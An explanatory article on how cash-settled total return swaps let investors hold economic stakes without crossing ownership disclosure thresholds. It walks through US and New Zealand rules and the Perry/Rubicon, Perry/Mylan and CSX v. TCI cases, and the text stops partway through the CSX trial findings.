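# Derivatives and Synthetic Positions Used to Stay Below Ownership Disclosure Thresholds

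## Ownership disclosure thresholds and how a total return swap works

Most countries with large stock markets require an investor to publicly disclose a holding in a listed company once it crosses a set percentage of the voting shares. The threshold is 5 percent in the United States and as little as 3 percent in some other countries. Legislators wrote these rules with buyers of shares in mind, but an investor can also take a position through a derivative, a contract whose value follows the price of something else. Some derivatives pay what a shareholder would earn without giving the investor any shares. The main one is the total return swap, which investors have used to take on the gains and losses on a tenth of a company or more without public disclosure.

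### Why large holders have to report

The US requirement comes from the Williams Act, which Congress passed as *Public Law 90-439* (1968) and which is named after its sponsor, Senator Harrison Williams. Before the Act, someone could buy a large block of shares on the exchange or in private deals and gain influence over a company's managers without the other shareholders knowing. Manuel Cohen, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described this gap in testimony that the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce published in *Takeover Bids* (1968). An older law required 10 percent holders to report how many shares they had, but not their plans or whose money they were using. Cash tender offers, in which a bidder asks shareholders directly to sell, had grown from under $200 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1965.

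Cohen gave an example of what a shareholder loses by not knowing a bidder's plans. A badly run company trades at $5 a share because investors expect the present managers to stay. A bidder offers $6, having worked out that anyone who controlled the company could liquidate it for $15 a share. A shareholder who knew of that plan would probably not sell at $6. On this reasoning, the arrival of a possible controller is relevant to what a share is worth, and it matters just as much to someone selling to an unknown buyer on the exchange.

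Managers and bidders also have interests here, and they conflict. Williams's first bill, in 1965, openly favored managers. Witnesses at later hearings objected that managers already had most of the advantages and that takeovers could benefit shareholders, so the sponsors revised the bill to favor neither side. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed this history in *Piper v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1977) and concluded that the Act's purpose was to protect investors and that neutrality was only a feature of it. The Act's effects are less neutral than its sponsors intended. In *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011), judges on the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, pointed out that a filing also alerts the company's managers, who can then prepare defenses. Filing also usually ends the bidder's chance to buy cheaply, because the price tends to rise once others learn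 that someone is accumulating shares. A bidder therefore has a financial reason to delay filing for as long as the law allows.

Congress first set the disclosure threshold at 10 percent, then lowered it to 5 percent in 1970 because buyers were stopping at 8 or 9 percent.

### The 5 percent test

Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, which the Williams Act added, applies to anyone who acquires beneficial ownership of more than 5 percent of a registered class of a company's voting shares. Rule 13d-3(a) defines a beneficial owner as anyone who has or shares either voting power (the power to vote a share or direct how someone else votes it) or investment power (the power to sell it or direct its sale). The power can come "through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship, or otherwise," so legal title does not matter.

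Beneficial ownership does not depend on profit either, which is why derivatives may allow investors to avoid disclosure. A fund manager who votes clients' shares is a beneficial owner even if the manager receives none of the dividends. An investor who receives all the gains and dividends on a share but has no say over its vote or sale is not a beneficial owner under this paragraph.

Shares count toward the disclosure threshold even if a broker bought them by mistake. In staff answers last updated in November 2026, the SEC (2017) describes a customer who told a broker to buy up to 4.9 percent of a company. The broker mistakenly bought more than 5 percent. Although the customer refused to pay for the excess, the staff say the customer must still file.

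A person must also count any shares that they have the right to acquire within 60 days, for instance by exercising an option or converting a bond. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and an investor holds warrants, exercisable now, for 6 million new ones. The new shares count toward both the company's total and the investor's holding, so the investor has 6 million of 106 million shares, or 5.7 percent, and must report. If the warrants become exercisable only in six months, they do not count yet unless the investor acquired them with the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control of the company. A physically settled swap, which ends with delivery of the shares, also gives a right to acquire shares, and it may count from the first day if the investor can close the contract at will. A cash-settled swap ends with a payment of money and gives no right to any shares, so the 60-day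 rule does not apply to it.

Paragraph (b) of the rule treats a person as the beneficial owner, even without voting or investment power under paragraph (a), when two conditions hold. First, the person directly or indirectly sets up or uses a trust, proxy, power of attorney, pool of shares, or "any other contract, arrangement, or device" with the purpose or effect (misprinted in the official text as "purpose of effect") of divesting that person of beneficial ownership or preventing it from vesting. Second, the person does so "as part of a plan or scheme to evade the reporting requirements."

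The wording leaves unclear whether an investor who never had a claim to the shares "prevents" ownership from vesting by choosing a swap instead. It also leaves unclear whether a scheme to evade requires some false appearance, or whether it is enough that the investor wanted to avoid filing. Most of the later US litigation over swaps concerns these two questions.

Investors also cannot escape the threshold by dividing a stake among allies. When two or more persons act together to acquire, hold or dispose of a company's shares, the statute treats them as a single person and adds up their holdings. The SEC's rules extended this to acting together on votes. When Williams introduced the bill, he explained that a syndicate could otherwise avoid reporting if no member owned more than the threshold, and the court in *GAF Corporation v. Milstein* later quoted his explanation. So three funds with 2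 percent each have to file if they have a common plan for the shares. The plan can be informal, and a court may infer it from circumstantial evidence, but the Second Circuit held that concerted activity in general is not enough. A judge has to find that the members acted together for one of the listed purposes.

In one SEC staff example, large shareholders who jointly hire an adviser to talk a company out of a share offering are a group. In another, investors who each decide alone whether to take part in a private share sale do not become a group just by negotiating its terms together.

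### What the three filings reveal

A holder who passes 5 percent normally files a Schedule 13D within five business days, down from ten calendar days under the earlier rule. The filer states who they are, where the purchase money came from, how many shares they have and what they traded in the last 60 days. They must also describe any plans for the company, such as a merger or a sale of its assets, and any contracts with other people over its securities. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) clarified the form's requirements for derivatives. Investors therefore disclose swaps on a Schedule 13D only when they already have to file one because of actual shares.

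Schedule 13G is much shorter. The statutory text in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *Section 13(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* lists the holder's identity, residence and citizenship, and the number of shares and nature of the interest, but not plans or sources of money. Banks, brokers, insurers, funds and similar institutions may use it for shares they hold in the ordinary course of business. Other passive investors may use it if they hold less than 20 percent. Holders who never made the kind of purchase that section 13(d) covers, such as a founder whose shares predate the company's registration, may also use it. The institutions and passive investors must not hold shares with the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control, but they may still talk to managers. In the SEC staff's view, a holder who calls for the sale of the company can no longer use Schedule 13G, and one who threatens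 to oppose its directors unless it changes a policy may also lose eligibility.

Investment managers with at least $100 million in listed US securities must file Form 13F, regardless of the size of their stake in any one company. Congress created the requirement in 1975. The form lists a manager's positions at the end of each quarter and is published up to 45 days later. It includes shares, some exchange-traded options and some convertible bonds, but not total return swaps. If a bank buys shares to hedge a client's swap, they appear on the bank's own form, combined with its other holdings and without the client's name.

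### A cash-settled swap from opening to close

The investor, or long party, gains when the share price rises, and the dealer, a bank, takes the other side. They agree on a number of shares, a starting price, an interest rate, payment dates and an end date. The number of shares multiplied by the price is the notional amount. No shares change hands between them, and the contract does not oblige either side to own any. As the Second Circuit described it, the investor pays interest as if it had borrowed the notional amount from the dealer, and the dealer pays the investor as if the investor owned the shares.

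The investor deposits only margin, which covers potential losses, rather than the full notional amount. If the share price falls, the dealer can demand more margin. If the investor cannot pay, the dealer can end the contract and take its losses out of the deposit.

The dealer now owes the investor every dollar by which the share rises. Banks rarely want that bet, so the dealer usually buys shares of its own as a hedge. What it loses on the swap it then gains on the hedge shares, and its profit comes from the interest and fees. How many shares it needs depends on the contract's delta, the amount by which a derivative's value moves when the share moves by one unit:

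hedge shares = delta × number of shares in the contract

The value of a total return swap moves one for one with the share price, so its delta is 1, and a dealer needs 4 million shares to hedge a swap on 4 million shares. A call option on the same number of shares might have a delta of 0.5. The dealer would then need 2 million shares, and would have to keep buying and selling them because an option's delta changes with the share price. Disclosure rules that count derivatives can also multiply the number of underlying shares by delta to convert a contract into an equivalent number of shares.

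A dealer can also hedge with another derivative, in which case someone further along the chain of trades usually buys the shares. Judge Ralph Winter described an example in a separate opinion in the Second Circuit case. Ahead of a failed 2006 buyout offer for the retailer Sears Canada, the hedge fund Pershing Square sold its 5.3 million shares and took cash-settled swaps with SunTrust, an American bank. SunTrust hedged with swaps of its own, and Pershing Square's shares went to the Bank of Nova Scotia. Neither the fund nor the Bank of Nova Scotia knew who was on the other side of the share sale.

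On each payment date, the two sides add any dividends to the change in the share price since the last date, then subtract the interest. The dealer pays the investor the result if it is positive, and the investor pays the dealer if it is negative. The next period starts from the new price. After the final payment, the dealer no longer needs its hedge shares and will normally sell them. However, the parties to a swap designed to settle in cash may agree to deliver the shares instead, according to a legal note on Mondaq (2008).

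### One quarter in figures

In this example, a company has 100 million shares priced at $50 each. An investor wants the economic return on 12 million of them and enters into swaps on 4 million shares with each of three banks. The total notional amount is $600 million, and the investor deposits 20 percent of this, or $120 million, as margin. Interest on the notional amount at 5 percent a year is $7.5 million a quarter. Three months later, the share price is $55 and the company has paid a dividend of $0.25 a share. The right-hand column shows the same quarter with a $5 fall in the share price instead of a $5 rise.

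| | Share rises to $55 | Share falls to $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Price change on 12 million shares | +$60.0 million | −$60.0 million |
| Dividends | +$3.0 million | +$3.0 million |
| Interest | −$7.5 million | −$7.5 million |
| Net result for the investor | +$55.5 million | −$64.5 million |
| As a percentage of margin | +46% | −54% |

A shareholder who had paid in full would have earned 10.5 percent over the same three months. Leverage magnifies losses as much as gains, so a fall in the share price to about $40.40 would have used up the entire deposit.

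Each bank neither gains nor loses from the change in the share price. In the rising case, it owes the investor $20 million of gains and $1 million of dividends, and its 4 million hedge shares have earned the same amount. It keeps $2.5 million of interest, from which it must cover the cost of funding the shares.

If the investor had bought 12 million shares outright, it would have crossed the disclosure threshold just after 5 million and had to file a Schedule 13D within days. Under the swaps, it cannot vote the shares or direct their sale, and it has no right to acquire them. Each bank owns 4 million hedge shares, or 4 percent of the company. Neither the investor nor any bank crosses 5 percent through these trades, unless a bank already held another 2 percent. The three holdings are counted separately only if the investor and the banks have no understanding about buying, holding, voting or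 selling the shares.

Splitting the position among three banks helps conceal it. A single bank would have needed a 12 percent hedge and would have had to report it, and any reader of that filing could have guessed that the bank was hedging for a large client. However, the three banks bid against one another for the same shares and pass the added cost on to the client.

### Ordinary reasons for using swaps

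Many investors use these swaps for reasons unrelated to disclosure, most obviously leverage. US margin rules ordinarily let an investor initially borrow only half the price of shares from a broker, so the position above would require $300 million of the investor's own capital if bought on margin, compared with $120 million through swaps.

Investors also use swaps to reduce tax. Pershing Square moved from Sears Canada shares to swaps to avoid unfavorable tax on a dividend. Britain charges a duty of 0.5 percent on most share purchases and none on cash-settled derivatives, so using a cash-settled swap instead of buying $600 million of shares would save $3 million. A swap may also cost the client less in total, even after the bank's charges, because a large bank can often borrow more cheaply than its client and already has the accounts needed to trade and hold shares in many countries.

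A fund's motive is therefore hard to infer. It can use the same contract, on the same terms, to get cheap leverage or to avoid disclosing its position, and often it wants both.

### Influence without votes

In a 2006 article that Judge Winter cites, the law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black wrote about hidden ownership, which is economic exposure to a company that an investor has not disclosed and may be able to turn into votes when it wants them. The investor usually gets the votes by closing the swaps and buying the dealers' hedge shares. It knows the dealers have 12 million shares to sell, because its own decision to close the swaps frees those shares.

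Winter thought this advantage overrated. A dealer may sell its hedge shares to anyone and will want the market price, so its former client buys on the same terms as any other buyer. If the shares trade heavily, the investor could have bought them without any swap. If they hardly trade at all, a dealer will find them too expensive to buy as a hedge and will probably refuse the contract. If trading falls between these extremes, an investor with swaps may have some confidence that a block will come onto the market, but a rival bidder can buy that block too, without having paid for any swaps. Winter concluded that someone who wants control ends up paying for both the swaps and the shares. He accepted that the answer changes if the dealer has agreed in advance to sell its hedge shares to the investor or to vote them in a certain way, because the investor would then be a beneficial owner.

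The example suggests that the two costs largely cancel out. Buying 12 million shares at $55 costs $660 million, but the swaps have just paid the investor $60 million in gains. The investor's net cost is $600 million plus $4.5 million in interest net of dividends, about the same as buying the shares at $50 with borrowed money. Winter made a similar point, that swaps on average leave the long party in much the same position as a direct purchase, or a worse one. This is a good answer to the complaint that swaps make shares cheap, but a weaker answer to a complaint about secrecy, because a direct purchaser would have had to file three months earlier, and the sellers and the managers would have known.

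Dealers' voting practices can also help the investor. According to Mondaq, some banks do not vote their hedge shares, or do not vote them in contested matters. If all 12 million hedge shares stay out of a vote, only 88 million remain, and an investor who also owns 4.9 million shares outright, just under the threshold, has 5.6 percent of the available votes. The larger effect is that nobody can vote those 12 million shares against the investor. Winter called this benefit speculative, because no one knows how the previous owners would have voted. He was equally skeptical that a bank would vote to please its client. A bank may do so, but the investor cannot compel it. In the Sears Canada contest, the Bank of Nova Scotia voted its shares in favor of the buyout, while Pershing Square opposed the offer as inadequate.

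Hedge shares are also hard for others to buy. In a company whose founders hold half the stock and never sell, 12 million hedge shares are 24 percent of the shares that trade. A rival bidder, or a short seller who has to buy shares back, faces a thinner market than the public figures suggest and can't learn why from any filing. The scarcity also raises the cost of the dealers' hedges, which the investor pays, and the investor loses the benefit of that scarcity when it closes the swaps and the shares become available again.

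An investor can get access to managers without holding any votes. Directors will generally listen to someone who bears the gains and losses on 12 percent of their company, partly because they know that this person could be a shareholder by the next annual meeting. Winter regarded this as the legitimate use of swaps by activist funds, in which a fund persuades managers to change policy, the share price rises, and the fund profits from its swaps. The Children's Investment Fund, the London hedge fund in the CSX case, went to the railroad's managers almost immediately after its first investment, and its representatives sometimes spoke of the swaps as if they were shares. When the managers showed little interest and a contest for board seats seemed likely, the fund cut back its swaps and bought shares that it could vote.

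## Perry Corporation's stakes in Rubicon and Mylan

Perry Corporation, a New York hedge fund manager, used swaps to separate the votes attached to shares from the gains and losses on them. In Rubicon, a New Zealand company, it kept the gains and losses on its shares but gave up the votes. Three years later, it did the opposite in the American drug maker Mylan, acquiring votes while avoiding the gains and losses. New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that Perry had no duty to disclose the Rubicon position. The Mylan position was subject to an ordinary US filing requirement, and Perry filed almost two months late.

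### Out of Rubicon and back

In early 2001 Perry was a major shareholder in Rubicon, a forestry and biotechnology company that owned 17.6 percent of Fletcher Challenge Forests. The journalist Chris Daniels reported that a rival investor, Guinness Peat Group (GPG), later put Perry's stake at 11.7 percent. New Zealand, like the United States, had a 5 percent disclosure threshold. According to *Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership* (Hu and Black, 2006), Perry sold 31 million shares to two dealers in May 2001 and entered into swaps with them on the same number of shares. The dealers, Deutsche Bank and UBS Warburg, kept the shares as hedges. On May 31 Perry reported that its holding had fallen to 4.9 percent, and it filed nothing further on Rubicon for a year.

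GPG bought 19.9 percent of Rubicon in mid-2002, believing this would make it the largest shareholder. About a week later, on July 11, Perry announced that its own stake had risen from 4.8 to 16 percent, according to Lesprom's *Perry Will Appeal Ruling Favoring GPG on Rubicon*. Perry had closed the swaps and bought 36 million shares from the banks.

Perry had those votes in time for a shareholder meeting on August 27 to decide whether Rubicon should sell its stake in Fletcher Challenge Forests. GPG wanted to use that stake for its own forestry plans. Rubicon (2002) announced on August 12 that GPG had asked the High Court to stop Perry from voting its shares and to order Perry to forfeit them.

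### The New Zealand judgments

Under the Securities Markets Act 1988, a person had a disclosable interest in shares if an "arrangement" or "understanding" gave them the power to acquire those shares. GPG said the banks had been warehousing the shares, or holding them for Perry until it wanted them. Perry's lawyer replied that the fund had only an economic interest and that the banks had no duty to hand over the shares.

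Justice Judith Potter of the High Court sided with GPG in *Ithaca (Custodians) Ltd v Perry Corporation* (2003). She found an understanding that Perry could get the shares back at will, and relied on several pieces of circumstantial evidence:

- Perry's head trader and a Deutsche Bank salesperson had used phrases such as "take the shares back."
- Perry had wanted to avoid disclosure.
- Perry and Rubicon were both confident that Perry could buy the shares back, and the shares were there when it wanted them.
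- Rubicon's board papers went on describing Perry as one of its largest shareholders. The chief executive, Luke Moriarty, testified that this description was loose and inaccurate, Panckhurst reported.

Potter ordered Perry to forfeit 12 million shares and to sell another 24 million on the market within 180 days. The total equals the 36 million shares that the banks had sold to Perry. The order would have reduced Perry's stake, by then 19.8 percent, to 7.2 percent.

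Five judges of the Court of Appeal reversed her decision in November 2003. According to the New Zealand Court of Appeal's *Court of Appeal Report for 2003*, they agreed that the return of the shares had been close to certain. Rubicon's shares traded so thinly that both banks were almost certain to keep their hedge shares for as long as the swaps lasted, and those shares would inevitably have been available to Perry afterwards. But they held that an understanding requires communication and consensus, and that it is only "market reality" when each side expects the other to act in its own commercial interest.

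The judges then reconsidered the evidence on this basis. Traders do not choose their words as lawyers do, and calling Perry a major shareholder was convenient shorthand among people who knew the true position. Avoiding disclosure was a legitimate reason to enter into a swap and did not imply a side deal. The judges gave most weight to how the banks organized their work, which Potter had treated as neutral. Sales staff dealt with clients but had no control over hedging, so they could not promise anyone the hedge shares.

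GPG then tried to appeal to the Privy Council in London, which turned it away, according to the NZ Herald.

The ruling makes disclosure depend on what the parties say to each other, however predictable the result. This is an odd test, because the more certain an investor is of getting the shares back, the less anyone needs to discuss it. The case also weakens Judge Winter's argument that a dealer will probably refuse a swap on thinly traded shares because hedging would cost too much. Perry solved that problem by selling the banks the shares it already held. An investor who holds no shares can't do this, so the method suits an existing shareholder who wants to drop below the threshold better than a newcomer building a stake.

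New Zealand was slow to respond. Parliament later received a Securities Legislation Bill that addressed the Perry issue, according to GlobalCapital's *How Securities Law Reform In New Zealand Will Impact Derivatives*. But Seuffert (2011) was still arguing for reform years afterwards in *Time to Tame the "Wild Beast" in the Wild West*. In August 2012 the Takeovers Panel proposed that investors disclose derivative positions above 5 percent while a company is under offer, the news site Scoop reported. Beaumont, Gillespie and Kember (2026) say in *Corporate M and A 2026* that the present 5 percent rule covers relevant interests, including those arising through derivatives. That wording covers a cash-settled swap only if the swap creates a relevant interest, and the Court of Appeal had found that Perry's did not.

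### Votes without exposure at Mylan

On July 26, 2004, Mylan agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals, offering 0.9 of a Mylan share for each King share. Perry owned 4.3 million King shares, on which it had a paper loss of $20.4 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Perry Corp* (2009), a settlement in which Perry neither admitted nor denied the findings. It turned this holding into a bet on the merger by selling Mylan shares short, which means borrowing shares and selling them. If the merger went through, its King shares would become Mylan shares, and it could use those to repay the loan. For each King share, Perry stood to gain the gap between the two prices when it made the trade:

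gap = 0.9 × Mylan share price − King share price

The gap exists because a merger can fail, and it narrows as investors become more confident that the merger will go through. On September 7 the investor Carl Icahn disclosed that he had 6.8 percent of Mylan and opposed the merger. In ten days the gap widened from $3.26 to $5.19.

Starting on September 8, Perry bought 26.6 million Mylan shares, or 9.89 percent of the company, to counter Icahn's votes. It bought 5.6 million of them on the open market and offset them with its existing short sales. It bought the other 21 million from two banks, which the NZ Herald named as Bear Stearns and Goldman Sachs. The banks borrowed Mylan shares and sold them to Perry. At the same time, they entered into swaps under which they would pay Perry for any fall in the share price. Perry would pay them for any rise, which would otherwise have cost them money because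 they had to return the borrowed shares. The swaps left neither side exposed to changes in Mylan's share price, while Perry held the voting rights.

The shares were worth about $492 million. After interest, the whole arrangement cost Perry $5.76 million, or about 22 cents a vote.

Perry told the banks to sell abroad or after hours, which kept the trades out of public reports. Secrecy also helped Perry financially because it could keep adding to its bet while the gap was wide. The gap would have narrowed if other investors had known that a holder of almost 10 percent would vote for the merger. By November 11, completing the merger would have turned Perry's original loss into a $21.3 million profit.

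Perry owned these shares and could vote them, so they clearly counted toward the US threshold. It had passed 5 percent by September 24, and under the rules of the time a Schedule 13D was due by October 3. One lawyer's first reaction was that Perry should file. Perry then asked a second lawyer, without mentioning the first. The second lawyer advised that Perry could wait and file a Schedule 13G after the end of the year, provided it had bought the shares in the ordinary course of its business. Neither lawyer examined whether buying votes was part of Perry's ordinary business.

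Perry's quarterly Form 13F, filed on November 12, listed 16.9 million Mylan shares. But the form leaves out swaps, so a reader would have taken Perry for an ordinary investor with about 6 percent of Mylan. Perry filed its Schedule 13D on November 29, after Icahn had announced a bid for Mylan and a news article had described the strategy.

King had to restate its earnings, and the companies called off the merger in February 2005, before Mylan's shareholders voted on it. By then, Icahn had sued Perry for "unlawful vote-buying."

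In July 2009, nearly five years after the purchases, the SEC censured Perry and fined it $150,000, less than 3 percent of what the votes had cost. It reasoned that an investor who buys shares to influence a merger vote is not buying them in the ordinary course of business, and so cannot delay filing. In its press release, the SEC (2009) called the purchases a "vote buying scheme," and the lawyer Steven Haas (2009), in *SEC Resolves Empty Voting Action Involving King-Mylan Merger*, also treated the case as one about voting. But the violation was a late filing, and the SEC did not find that voting shares without economic exposure to them was unlawful.

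### Hidden ownership and empty voting

Hu and Black used both cases in *The New Vote Buying* (2006) and its companion papers, which compare each investor's voting ownership with their net economic ownership. Voting ownership is the percentage of votes the investor can cast or direct. Net economic ownership is the investor's combined exposure to the share price through shares and derivatives. It can be zero, or negative if the investor gains when the price falls.

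Before Perry closed its swaps, it had less than 5 percent of Rubicon's votes but about 16 percent of the economic exposure. This was hidden ownership, which Hu and Black call "morphable" when the investor can probably obtain the votes on request. Outsiders usually cannot verify whether the votes are available, because that depends on market custom and the dealer's incentives.

A fund can also fail to convert its synthetic position into shares. Pershing Square never obtained the hedge shares at Sears Canada. Ontario's securities regulator then barred the Bank of Nova Scotia from voting those shares, and the buyout narrowly failed.

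In the United States, the technique avoids disclosure only while the expectation stays informal, a point at issue in the CSX litigation. Hu and Black (2008) call this "soft parking" in *Equity and Debt Decoupling and Empty Voting II* and acknowledge that its boundaries are fuzzy.

An empty voter has many more votes than economic exposure. Perry had almost 10 percent of Mylan's votes and no exposure to its shares, but its King shares gave it an interest in Mylan paying more for King, while Mylan's other shareholders would have wanted to pay less. By November Perry held 8.6 million King shares. If Mylan had raised its offer by a tenth of a Mylan share per King share, Perry would have received about $16 million more at a Mylan price of $18.50, and the swaps would have protected it from any resulting fall in that price.

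### The examples they collected

Hu and Black listed 21 examples of hidden ownership and empty voting in 2006, more than 25 in the next version, and over 80, from more than 20 countries, in 2008. The second list is split about evenly between the two patterns, and most of the investors on it are hedge funds.

Some empty voters borrow shares just before the record date, the day that fixes who may vote at a meeting, and return them soon afterwards. In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners owned about 1 percent of the property company British Land, borrowed another 8 percent and voted more than 9 percent of the shares in favor of breaking up the company. Borrowing $800 million of shares for a week would cost about $31,000 at the fee of about 0.2 percent a year that Hu and Black give for most companies. US margin rules, however, bar lending shares for voting purposes in many circumstances.

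The 2008 list added some much larger hidden stakes. An Austrian and Russian group used cash-settled options to build a 32 percent position in Sulzer, a Swiss engineering company, before announcing it. The chief executive of Zürcher Kantonalbank, one of the dealers, resigned over the affair, and within months Switzerland began counting cash-settled call options toward its disclosure thresholds. Companies had also started using these methods to defend themselves. The Hungarian oil company MOL, facing a takeover, bought back almost half of its own shares and lent most of them to two banks. MOL could not vote its own shares, but the banks could, and the market expected them to support MOL's managers.

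These lists show that the methods exist and can involve very large stakes, but they are little evidence of how common the methods are. Hu and Black gathered the cases from news stories, regulators' studies and people who came to their talks, and some entries are only market rumors.

### Objections to disclosure

Hu and Black proposed that large investors disclose both their votes and their economic exposure, positive or negative. The same positions would count toward the disclosure threshold and appear in the filing. Investors would also report shares they had lent or borrowed, and any significant empty voting.

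American readers often asked whether the problem was important enough to need new rules. *Hedge funds fill empty voting* (Scott, 2007) reported that the law professor Jill Fisch doubted that empty voting was widespread and pointed out that managers may ignore most shareholder votes because they are not binding. Her point about binding votes is fair for ordinary resolutions, but Mylan's merger required a binding vote, as do board elections. It also has little bearing on hidden ownership, where the concern is who may be about to take control. Hu and Black answered the question about frequency with their longer list and with figures from Britain, where filings during takeover bids rose by about 19 percent once cash-settled derivatives counted. New Zealand's Takeovers Panel faced the same difficulty in 2012, when it had no evidence on whether nondisclosure was causing a problem, and little such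 evidence is available without a disclosure rule.

Another objection is that separating votes from exposure can be useful. Hu and Black concede that borrowed votes can help an active shareholder overcome the apathy of small investors, as Laxey may have done, and that a hidden stake can make a takeover bid profitable enough to attempt. Disclosure would reduce that profit. The hedge fund Atticus Capital told the *Wall Street Journal* that it routinely used derivatives to avoid tipping off competitors. Hu and Black nonetheless thought that investors and the public should know who a company's major shareholders are, and that share prices are more accurate when they do. In October 2007, 14 of London's largest hedge funds also asked European regulators to require disclosure of derivative positions.

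Fisch also worried about ordinary investors, who may own an option as protection against a crash and would not expect to lose their votes because of it. This concern applies less to disclosure than to the 2008 paper's further proposal to let companies restrict the votes of empty voters.

An NZ Herald commentary on the Rubicon ruling accepted that the law might change but argued that any new rule should give the market certainty, since the case had lasted almost two years. A numerical threshold for economic exposure would help, because a court could count the shares referenced by Perry's swaps without having to decide what a trader and a salesperson had understood each other to mean.

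## CSX against The Children's Investment Fund, 2006–2011

The New Zealand judges had to decide what Perry and its banks had understood each other to mean, but the US anti-evasion rule, Rule 13d-3(b), can apply without any such understanding. In 2008 the railroad company CSX asked a federal court in New York to apply the rule to The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), which held cash-settled swaps and was run from London by Christopher Hohn. The trial judge held that TCI legally counted as the owner of the shares its banks had bought as hedges. On appeal, the judges disagreed about swaps and left the question open. One of them, Judge Winter, wrote a separate opinion disagreeing with the trial ruling, and a court adopted his view in 2026.

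### Building the position

Most of what is known about the campaign comes from Judge Lewis Kaplan's trial findings in *CSX Corporation v. The Children’s Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP*. TCI began studying US railroads in the second half of 2006. It chose CSX because it thought the company ran less efficiently than its rival Norfolk Southern and had more old contracts at below-market prices. The investment would pay off only if CSX changed its policies, and Kaplan concluded that TCI meant to force changes from the start.

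TCI took its first position on October 20, 2006, with swaps on 1.4 million shares.

| Date | Exposure as a share of CSX | Form |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2006 | 1.7% | Swaps |
| Mid-November 2006 | 2.7% | Swaps |
| End of December 2006 | 8.8% | Swaps |
| January 22, 2007 | 10.5% | Swaps |
| February 15, 2007 | 13.6% | Swaps |
| April 18, 2007 | 15.1% | Swaps and 17.6 million shares |
| December 19, 2007 | About 15% | Swaps on about 11%, and 17.8 million shares |

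TCI's swaps passed the equivalent of 5 percent of CSX's shares on December 6, 2006. An investor who reached 5 percent that day by buying shares would have had to file a Schedule 13D by the middle of the month, but TCI did not file until a year later.

The fund divided the swaps among eight banks and watched the size of each bank's contracts so that no bank's hedge would exceed 5 percent of CSX's shares. Three banks could barely have hedged a 14 percent position within that limit, but using eight left room for any CSX shares the banks owned for other reasons.

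TCI told CSX about its position almost immediately. It first said that it had about $100 million of CSX stock, and two weeks later it put the figure at $300 million. According to CSX's witnesses, TCI partner Snehal Amin told them that the swaps could become shares at any time, and in February 2007 he said that TCI "owned" 14 percent of CSX. Amin disputed these accounts at trial, but Kaplan believed CSX's witnesses.

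In December 2006 TCI sent Goldman Sachs a plan for a leveraged buyout of CSX, a purchase of the whole company mostly with borrowed money. It asked the bank to keep the plan confidential, partly because TCI's holding was not public. Hohn was more open with other hedge funds and told a manager at one of them to buy CSX. Kaplan found that Hohn was trying to place CSX shares with investors who would support TCI.

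### From swaps to shares

At the start of March 2007, TCI still owned no CSX shares. It then made the antitrust filing that US law requires before a very large share purchase. After the waiting period ended, it closed some swaps and bought shares, keeping its total exposure roughly constant.

Kaplan saw no sign that swaps had lost their financing advantages, so he looked for another reason. CSX had shown little interest in a buyout and had refused the high-level meetings TCI wanted. A proxy fight, in which shareholders solicit votes for their own board candidates, was becoming likely, and TCI could be certain of the votes only on shares it owned. On April 18 CSX mentioned in its quarterly report that TCI had a significant position in CSX shares and derivatives, but did not give its size. TCI then almost stopped trading. It held shares amounting to a little over 4 percent of CSX, still below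 the threshold, and swaps on more than 10 percent.

In August the fund reduced its exposure by nearly 2 million shares, citing the risk of new railroad regulation. The same month it met a firm that organizes proxy campaigns, and by September 20 it was telling the firm that a contest was likely.

On October 30 TCI began closing its swaps with six of the banks and replacing them with swaps at Deutsche Bank and Citigroup. It moved exposure equal to about 9 percent of CSX, ending with swaps on 28.4 million shares at Deutsche Bank and 18 million at Citigroup. It left swaps on 1,000 shares with each of the other six to obscure where it had concentrated its swaps. Hohn said commercial banks were safer in the credit crisis, but also admitted discussing whether these two would help in a vote. Kaplan was not fully persuaded by the safety argument, since Citigroup was itself in trouble that November.

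The move broke TCI's earlier limit. Deutsche Bank's hedge alone came to 6.8 percent of CSX, based on the share count the funds later used in their filing. TCI was evidently now willing to let a bank hold more than 5 percent for a chance at getting the bank's votes.

TCI already had a good relationship with Deutsche Bank. Austin Friars, a hedge fund inside the bank, owned CSX shares. In March 2007 the fund invited TCI to listen to a call with John Snow, a former CSX chief executive, and to suggest questions. Austin Friars planned to ask whether private equity could run a railroad, and TCI thought this was a great question. Deutsche Bank also analyzed the buyout plan and judged CSX a "terrific" candidate.

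### 3G and the joint filing

A second hedge fund, 3G Capital Partners, took a smaller position, mostly in shares. Alexandre Behring managed 3G, and a related fund had invested in TCI since TCI began. Early in 2007 Behring asked Hohn about TCI's railroad holdings. 3G bought its first CSX shares on February 9. Four days later Hohn emailed Amin about excitement in the stock and said he wanted to discuss their friend Alex.

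3G soon paused, then resumed buying on March 29, the day Behring met Amin in New York. Its purchases on April 2 made up about 90 percent of that day's trading in CSX, and by April 17 it had 4.4 percent of the company. In late summer it sold more than 40 percent of its shares. It resumed buying on September 26, when Behring and Amin met again. By November it had 4.1 percent in shares and 0.8 percent in swaps, just under the disclosure threshold even if both counted.

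Neither fund owned 5 percent of the shares outright, but the Second Circuit later calculated that together they did by April 10, 2007. If they were already a group, they were breaking the law by late April even if the swaps did not count.

The Children's Investment Fund and 3G Capital filed a joint Schedule 13D on December 19, 2007, a week after the date they gave for forming a group. The filing listed 8.3 percent of CSX in shares and disclosed both funds' swaps, but disclaimed ownership of the shares that banks held to hedge those swaps. In January the funds nominated five candidates, including Hohn and Behring, for the twelve seats on the board. CSX offered to nominate three of the five, plus a fourth person acceptable to both sides, but the talks failed. CSX sued in March 2008, and the trial took two days in May.

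### What the banks did with their shares

Kaplan ruled on June 11, 2008, two weeks before the shareholder meeting. He had strong evidence that the banks hedged their swaps by buying CSX shares. Four of the banks had bought shares every time they entered into a swap with TCI. Merrill Lynch had done so for 15 of its 16 swaps and Credit Suisse for 14 of 16. The banks bought almost exactly as many shares as each swap covered, usually on the same day. When TCI closed a swap, the bank nearly always sold the same number of shares that day.

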